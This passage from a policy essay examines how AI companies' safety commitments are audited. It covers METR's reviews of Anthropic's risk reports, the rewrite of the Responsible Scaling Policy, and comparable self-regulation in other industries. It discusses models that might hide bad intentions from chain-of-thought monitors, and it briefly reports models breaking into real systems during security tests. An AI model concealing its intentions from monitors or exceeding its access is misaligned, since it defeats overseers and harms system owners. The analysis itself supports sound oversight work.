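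A review can falsely reassure people outside the company. The conflict of interest that undermined Gujarat's old audits is worse when the reviewer also sells the company consulting or model testing, although a reviewer with a good reputation has a reason to protect it.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research has found that people perform better when they expect an audit. But the improvement at the phone factory Bernstein studied lasted only as long as the visit, which is a reason for caution.

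### What METR saw and what it concluded

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how these problems arise in practice, although the reviews are about risk rather than compliance. Four are especially informative.

| Review | What METR worked from | Did it agree that the risk was low? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions, one staff interview | Yes | The model might hide bad intentions without obvious signs |
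| May 2026: AI that automates research | The report and other non-public material | Yes, on other evidence | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026: misaligned models | Anthropic's internal report only | Yes, as a best guess | Monitoring looked weaker than public evidence suggested |
| November 2026: AI that automates research | Private report and extensive internal data | Yes | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

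METR agreed with the main conclusion every time, so the verdicts alone would tell a reader little. The reservations are much more informative.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was very little risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and an outside one, as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose.

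METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in detail. In August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of the risk report. METR also received the draft internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that METR knew of every unusual way to improve the model's performance.

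Anthropic initially replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that the model produces before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because Anthropic reads the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them, and their absence from the chain of thought is then poor evidence that the model is safe.

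Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. Companies make this kind of mistake when they fill in forms from memory, and it would have gone uncorrected if METR had relied on the form alone. METR caught it by asking a follow-up question about a point that mattered to the argument.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. This is a clever design because employees can't adjust their accounts to fit answers they haven't seen. But METR completed only one interview before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistency, which is mildly reassuring. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted the company, one interview had a 20% chance of reaching such a person, while ten would have had about an 89% chance.

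METR couldn't check some of the information Anthropic gave it. It had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also asked whether any staff had reported breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage, one of the few compliance questions in the review. Anthropic said it had received no such reports, but the value of that answer depends on whether staff would have reported a breach.

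Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's criticism. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic fixed more than these totals suggest. METR's main remaining disagreement concerned the possibility that Opus 4 might have learned to behave badly by something like instinct, without written reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR thought this unlikely, and judged the risk to be low partly because the model's abilities were limited.

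### When the argument is weaker than the conclusion

In March 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the report Anthropic issued in February, and the other covered a revised draft from 3 March. Readers could therefore see what METR thought of the report before Anthropic changed it. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict on the corrected version, outsiders don't learn how good the company's first attempt was.

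METR did the same in May for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and here the first version mattered more. Anthropic had argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and questions framed in a way that made the replies hard to rely on. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument covered full automation of research but left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before that point.

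METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not shown it. A review that gave only a yes or a no would have hidden the weakness of Anthropic's argument, which matters because an equally weak argument about the next model may lead to the wrong answer.

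Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) using only the internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

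In October 2026, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In May, by contrast, evidence from outside the report had made METR more comfortable with Anthropic's conclusion. The redactions in October 2025 were mostly technical details that didn't affect the rest of the document, but this was no longer true a year later.

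The latest of the four, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and drew on much deeper access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is close to a compliance finding, because thresholds in safety frameworks usually trigger some duty, and a company that misjudges whether it has crossed one may unknowingly fail to meet that duty.

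Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material to give METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might eventually have found the missing set anyway, but it found the set in August because it was preparing for an outside review.

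### Who can edit the review

Almost every review of this kind passes through the company before the public sees it, and the terms have varied a good deal.

For its October 2025 review, METR was bound by a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic read the review before publication. They informally understood that Anthropic would check for leaked secrets rather than approve METR's opinions, and Anthropic made no changes. For the October 2026 review, Anthropic had a formal right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR reports making only minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments.

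Even if a company never vetoes a review, its power to do so leaves readers unsure whether the published reviews are only the milder ones. Nothing indicates that Anthropic blocked a harsher review, and the October review is itself critical.

For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR used a similar statement in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text.

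A statement like that takes little effort to make and is very useful. It lets readers treat most of the public version as complete and shows them where they have only METR's word. In November, they had to rely on that word for important findings. Alongside its review, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work, and estimated that the company was advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR said the public text left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The analysis of what might slow the acceleration was among the missing parts.

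ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot." McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

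That is a legitimate reason, but a company could also give it to hide something embarrassing. A good way to tell the difference is to have someone who has seen the full text comment publicly on the redactions, as Anthropic asked METR to do in the October 2025 review. Its comments were to cover how much was redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any disagreement. METR judged the redactions reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some of what it was withholding about the differences between models.

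### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer, though no law or outside body required it to. The 2026 version of Anthropic's own policy, as quoted by thezvi, commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review of its risk reports. The rules also keep changing. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes since the previous report to the scope of redactions and to how the company governs and reviews such reports.

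The METR team that has worked inside Anthropic since October 2026 has better terms, because the company gave up its veto over what the team publishes. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA adds that researchers had worried that AI companies had too much influence over supposedly independent reviews.

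The new terms don't apply to every outside evaluator. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic will sort its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to what they can see and whether they need Anthropic's permission to publish. Reports from evaluators who need permission deserve more caution, so each report ought to state the evaluator's tier near the top.

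Evaluators must also be independent of the developer. According to Punto Informatico, this means, for example, that they own no shares in it and take no funding from it. That rule would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it is less clear how it would apply to Accenture, one of the firms Anthropic has approached, since consulting firms normally charge a fee. If Anthropic pays some evaluators and not others, readers need to know which ones it pays.

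Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged in a published note that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people for the job, and that it has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

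The last point is the hardest to answer. When Amodei promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, the comparison was with supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Doing so would bring bad publicity, and METR could tell people what had happened, but a company under enough pressure might do it anyway.

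The complaint about friendships is weaker as a prediction of what METR will publish. METR called one of Anthropic's reports inadequate in May and another "far from adequate" in October, which an organisation anxious to please Anthropic would not have done. Friendships may still have led METR to soften a phrase or leave a question unasked, and outsiders cannot rule that out. The simplest protection would be a second reviewer without the same friendships.

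Amodei also promised, in a passage Gyges quotes, that the embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. METR's work inside Anthropic may therefore come to include the compliance reviews that its earlier work left out.

### Assurance levels

These reviews range from reading a single document to months of work with internal data, and a company could truthfully call any of them an independent review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

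| Level | Position in January 2026 | What a favourable result would let a reader conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline | A particular system has the properties that the auditor examined, provided that the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The company's wider practices also look sound, with less reliance on its word |
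| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Much the same with fewer assumptions, though serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything important |

The table's most useful lesson, in the bottom row, is that as of January 2026 no audit of a leading AI developer could rule out deliberate deception by the company. METR's questionnaire and interview in 2025 were a sensible attempt to make lying harder, but they relied mostly on what Anthropic chose to provide. The October 2026 review relied on a single document that Anthropic had written. Embedding staff moves towards AAL-2, since they can look for themselves and see more of the organisation, but whether it reaches that level depends on what they check.

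Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. METR's 2025 review was an early step towards this, because it covered Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and other models within a defined scope. Without such limits, a company could keep citing a favourable review of a model long after replacing it with a far more capable one.

To protect independence, they propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat experiment suggests they are right to emphasise this. They also propose a nonprofit body to oversee the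 auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted its recommendations. That is a reason to look carefully at how much auditing the paper recommends, but it is little reason to doubt the warning that the upper two levels are not yet achievable, since would-be auditors have little to gain from admitting this.

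Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, has a more basic doubt. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* expresses the worry that talk of auditing is premature. AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

Cotra's argument is persuasive about risk reviews. METR's reservations in May and October were largely that Anthropic had relied on evidence more heavily than the evidence warranted, and a better-paid or more independent auditor would have faced the same problem. The argument applies much less to compliance reviews, because checking whether two people approved every copy of a model's weights, or whether the meeting after a release took place, doesn't require a mature science of AI risk. Companies could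 commission compliance reviews now, while that science develops.

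## When a commitment is changed or withdrawn

A company can usually rewrite its own promises, so it can pass a compliance review without keeping the ones it first made. Suppose a bakery's sign promises deliveries every evening. On Tuesday the baker learns that the van will be in the garage on Thursday, and changes "every evening" to "most evenings". An inspector who comes on Friday and checks only the current sign will find the bakery compliant, even though it made no deliveries on Thursday.

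Anyone monitoring a commitment has to track changes to its wording as well as the organisation's conduct. If a company makes ten promises, keeps eight and deletes the other two before they are due, it has kept 100% of its current promises but only 80% of those it made.

### Climate targets that disappeared

In 2017 Finnair, Finland's national airline, announced a target of cutting its carbon emissions intensity by about 17% from the 2013 level by 2020. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Someone who read only these ambitious new targets would not have learned whether the airline had met the old one.

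Many companies have stopped reporting on unmet emissions targets before the final results were due. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, classed such targets as "disappeared". They followed 1,041 companies that had emissions targets ending in 2020 and had reported their targets and progress to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought.

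| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

Only 12% of the companies that reported a result had missed their target. But Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for 117 of the 320 companies whose targets had disappeared, and 63% of those 117 would have missed. If the same rate held for all 320, about 28% of the whole sample missed their target.

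Some targets probably disappeared for innocent reasons. Jiang and colleagues think that some companies quietly dropped targets they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with more ambitious ones that ended later. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020. In the energy industry, only two companies reported missing a target, while about 39% had a target disappear.

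Targets also disappeared more often in countries that put a price on carbon or made companies disclose environmental information. This may be because missing a target has worse consequences there, which makes dropping it more attractive. If so, pressure to meet targets can lead companies to drop them unless someone also watches for deletions.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after companies missed their targets. Media sentiment and ratings had, however, improved when companies announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target without facing a measurable penalty for missing it.

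The three companies whose failures reached the press, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4% worse. Two cases are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues reasonably worry that the public may punish candid companies more than those that hide a failure. Readers who want honest reporting have reason to judge a company more harshly for dropping a target without saying so than for admitting it missed one.

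It is hard to find out which targets vanished. The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies, and Columbia News Service reports that CDP has removed the limited search it once offered the public.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed over several versions. The first version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) promised in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safeguards for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

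The first version of Anthropic's policy left the company little room to blame competitors if it weakened its commitments. A footnote stated that Anthropic's models were not allowed to pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models" did. The company could substantially loosen the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the measures as ones the company was "unilaterally adopting" and the pause as perhaps the most notable.

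The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. As worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote to the rule on policy changes, while the opening summary still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

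In May 2025 Anthropic made a smaller change, narrowing the range of threats that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that handle model weights, so a reviewer would no longer have to ask whether a senior engineer could steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question were more likely to come from users getting round a model's filters than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put ASL-3 protections into use.

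Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Promise in May 2025 | What happened to it in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
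| Pause training of more capable models until the required security is ready | No general promise; Anthropic would delay highly capable models if it had a clear lead, or if its rivals all had strong safeguards that it had yet to match |
| Security against state-level thieves once a model can dramatically speed up AI progress | Became a recommendation to the industry |
| A written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Dropped; Anthropic recommends a similar argument to the industry at a higher threshold |
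| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| A third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year | Kept |
| Staff can report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Strengthened; staff have a choice of recipients, and at least one is a director if the report concerns the officer |

The table shows that Anthropic weakened its policy by giving up promises about future models, but kept its existing protections and improved the channel for complaints. Future models may be far more dangerous than those of February 2026.

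### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it lacked good evidence that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On this point, Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

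Another argument in the policy is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The fullest defence of the rewrite comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led it but was giving his own views. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can tie a company to the wrong actions, and that staff may spend their time meeting the letter of a requirement that does little for safety. He writes that the old policy pushed Anthropic to build better defences against misuse, but that its emphasis on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from more ordinary security work.

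Karnofsky also writes that keeping the promise might have required Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the matching protections ready by then without one of these steps.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describe how their view of the rewritten policy went from rather negative to more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, whatever its policy required. They also thought that keeping the promise to pause and then using the footnote to escape it would have given the company a reason to play down its contribution to the risk. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its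 risks and plans.

Williams and Freund were still concerned that dropping a public promise would make it less embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that other companies might copy the retreat without the new reports. They also suggested that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. This is a strong point, because the difficulty of pausing while rivals continue doesn't explain why a company couldn't promise to employ a certain number of people.

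### What the critics object to

Some of the sharpest critics agree that the old policy was unworkable, but object that Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a promise it then withdrew. Oliver Habryka, quoted by thezvi, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, quoted the promise in bold and suggested that the critic had not read it.

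People may have decided whether to work for Anthropic, or how hard to criticise it, partly because of assurances about its policy. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have taken it as a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Only some of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy were new. It learned from experience that its test results were often inconclusive, and a company should be able to correct a policy that relied on clearer ones. But it already knew about competition in 2023, when it said in a footnote that it would not use rivals' models as an excuse. Karnofsky himself writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

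The timing also counts against Anthropic. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, since a company hardly needs a promise to stop doing something unprofitable. If the company can withdraw the promise once the cost becomes clear, outsiders get little protection when they most need it. Anthropic may have been right to change the policy, but readers would still be right to rely less on its next expensive promise. They can rely somewhat more on promises that will stay cheap to keep, such as publishing regular risk reports.

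thezvi, who thinks that Anthropic broke important promises, nevertheless thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break them. Quietly weakening a rule just before releasing a model that would have violated it would have been much worse.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also took competitors into account in the frameworks they published in the first half of 2025. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta based its thresholds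 on whether a model would make possible a catastrophe that was not possible with existing tools.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to monitor, because using it requires a public announcement. Outsiders would struggle to tell when Google DeepMind's condition applied. Meta's standard could loosen whenever a rival released a more dangerous model, but the framework's wording would stay the same, so comparing versions would not reveal the change.

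Such clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose two bakeries each promise to keep giving away their bread as long as the other does too. If each wrongly suspects the other of stopping, both may stop, and each will think it is within its rights.

Conditional promises can also push standards up. Anthropic's version 3.0 commits it to match rivals' safeguards if all those with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. But Anthropic must have "strong evidence" of this, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and requires Anthropic to raise them only under certain conditions. When information is missing, the default is now to carry on, where it used to be caution.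 AI developers therefore have a practical reason to want credible monitoring of one another, since without it these clauses may never take effect.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that all four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. They called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The Institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind in particular to reverse the change.

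One of the reviewers, Stuart Russell, went further and said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's plans but is fairly close to what its policy permits. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the company could report that the risk across the industry was high and go ahead anyway. If it relied heavily on the argument that its rivals were just as dangerous, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

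### Telling a revision from an evasion

A company may change a commitment in good faith or to escape it, and the new text can be the same either way, so outsiders have to judge the change partly by how the company made it.

Advance notice gives staff and outsiders time to object. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to update the public version before any change took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish a change on the day the change takes effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which met the old rule only if the new text took effect later that day. A month's notice would be reasonable for any change that weakens a promise. Changes that strengthen a promise can take effect at once, and so can emergency changes if the company announces them as emergencies.

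Readers also need the earlier versions of a commitment, with dates. Anthropic's policy updates page is a good example because it links to every version since 2023. An independent copy would be safer still, because an organisation's own records can disappear, as the American open-government records did.

Marked changes save readers from comparing long documents line by line. By the start of July 2026, Anthropic had posted marked-up copies of its policy for version 2.2 and for three small updates to version 3.0, but not for version 3.0 itself. The changelog entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one of which refers readers to the announcement. Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change, yet the word "pause" does not appear in the announcement. Anthropic did disclose the change in the policy's introduction, which explains that the company no longer promises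 to keep its risks acceptable regardless of what rivals do. But for a complete rewrite, a table showing what happened to each old promise would be much more useful than a changelog entry or a marked-up copy.

The company should also give a reason for each change. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. A reason is more convincing if it rests on something the company has learned since it made the promise, and if it would have justified the change even when the promise was easy to keep. Anthropic recognises this problem in its policy, where it undertakes to try not to lower a goal in its safety roadmap simply because it can't reach it. The roadmap's first update, in April 2026, was easy to accept because Anthropic had launched the security research projects it had promised, and it replaced the goal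 of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

A promise is harder to drop for convenience when people outside management must approve the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring the consent of the Trust's disinterested trustees to weaken a promise would be a stronger safeguard. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for the company's risk reports, but not changes to the policy.

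Finally, the company should report how well it kept the old promises up to the day it replaced them. Anthropic did something close to this in October 2024, when it published the second version of its policy along with its lapses under the first. Besides the late and weak tests, it admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy had called for.

A closing report on version 2.2 would have been especially useful for the threshold at which a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that it was getting harder to be sure. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks rather than rely on that judgement alone. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, so anyone later reviewing Anthropic against the current policy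 would have no reason to ask whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the old one.

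## What happens after a breach

A company that finds a promise too expensive can rewrite it, or it can break it and hope that nobody notices. If the company cares only about money, it will keep the promise when:

cost of keeping it < chance of being found out × loss if found out

Suppose an AI developer has promised to test its models' hacking abilities only on computers that can't reach the internet. Keeping the promise costs $20 million, and exposure would cost $100 million in fines and lost business. The expected cost of a breach is $10 million if the chance of exposure is 10%, and $30 million if the chance is 30%. Breaking the promise saves the company money only if the chance is below 20%.

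Monitoring makes a breach more likely to come to light, but it affects this company only if someone reacts to what the auditor reports. Even a huge fine has no effect if nobody can detect the breach. The chance in the formula therefore has to cover every step between the breach and the loss. If outsiders detect half of all breaches and a regulator acts on 40% of those, the company faces a 20% chance of a penalty for each breach.

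The formula leaves out several motives. Some staff believe in the promise and may have joined because of it. Security engineers and auditors have professional standards and may refuse to sign off on something false. A company also deals repeatedly with the same customers, regulators and rivals, and will want them to believe its next promise. In principle the loss should include the value of this trust, but few managers could estimate it.

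The formula also treats the company as one person. A manager whose bonus depends on a spring release may break a promise that the company would be better off keeping, because the manager may have left by the time the company is fined.

### Promises without penalties

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties for more than a decade. Its reputation had collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. In 1989 its main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

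Under the design described in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), members adopted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices but didn't set specific results to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose which waste and by how much, so using less office paper might be enough. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

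King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies that had not joined. They used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release. A facility's score was the gap between that estimate and what it reported.

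The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. Someone who looked only at members' falling emissions could easily have credited Responsible Care with progress that other companies were making faster without it.

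The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that the programme didn't help. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Their estimate then depended only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there weren't many.

A second study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with a different weakness. If the companies whose pollution was hardest to reduce were the keenest to join, members would compare badly with non-members even if the programme was helping them. The study therefore predicted whether a plant's owner would join partly from the circumstances of the owner's other plants. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but it wouldn't directly reduce pollution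 at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

A study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants owned by non-members. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the same company's other plants. That is debatable for a programme meant to spread good practice, although the researchers tested it statistically. Still, two studies with different methods found no benefit, which is fairly persuasive.

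The trade association later changed the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the findings by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Neither study can show whether outside checks helped, because King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's end in 2001, the year before certification began. Both studies are evidence against promises without checks or penalties, so citing them against the certified version would be a mistake. The experience in Gujarat suggests that the value of certification would depend heavily on who chose and paid the certifiers.

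King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's association of plant operators, which was backed by a government regulator. The association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to detect a breach and have no stake in overlooking it.

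### When legal pressure makes self-policing real

Frequent inspections by a regulator may affect companies differently from threats of penalties. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

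One explanation is that an empty commitment stays risky for as long as frequent inspections continue. But a facility that signs up to escape a particular penalty may get what it wants immediately. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's willingness to do the right thing but can't replace traditional enforcement.

Regulators didn't choose at random which facilities to watch or threaten, so other differences between the facilities may explain part of the pattern. Evidence from factories also may not apply to AI models. But the finding is a reason to be wary of pledges that companies sign under pressure. When six AI developers signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, lawmakers were increasingly calling for regulation, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes. If the companies signed partly to prevent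 a law, inspections matter more than the fact that they signed.

### How an AI pledge can acquire consequences

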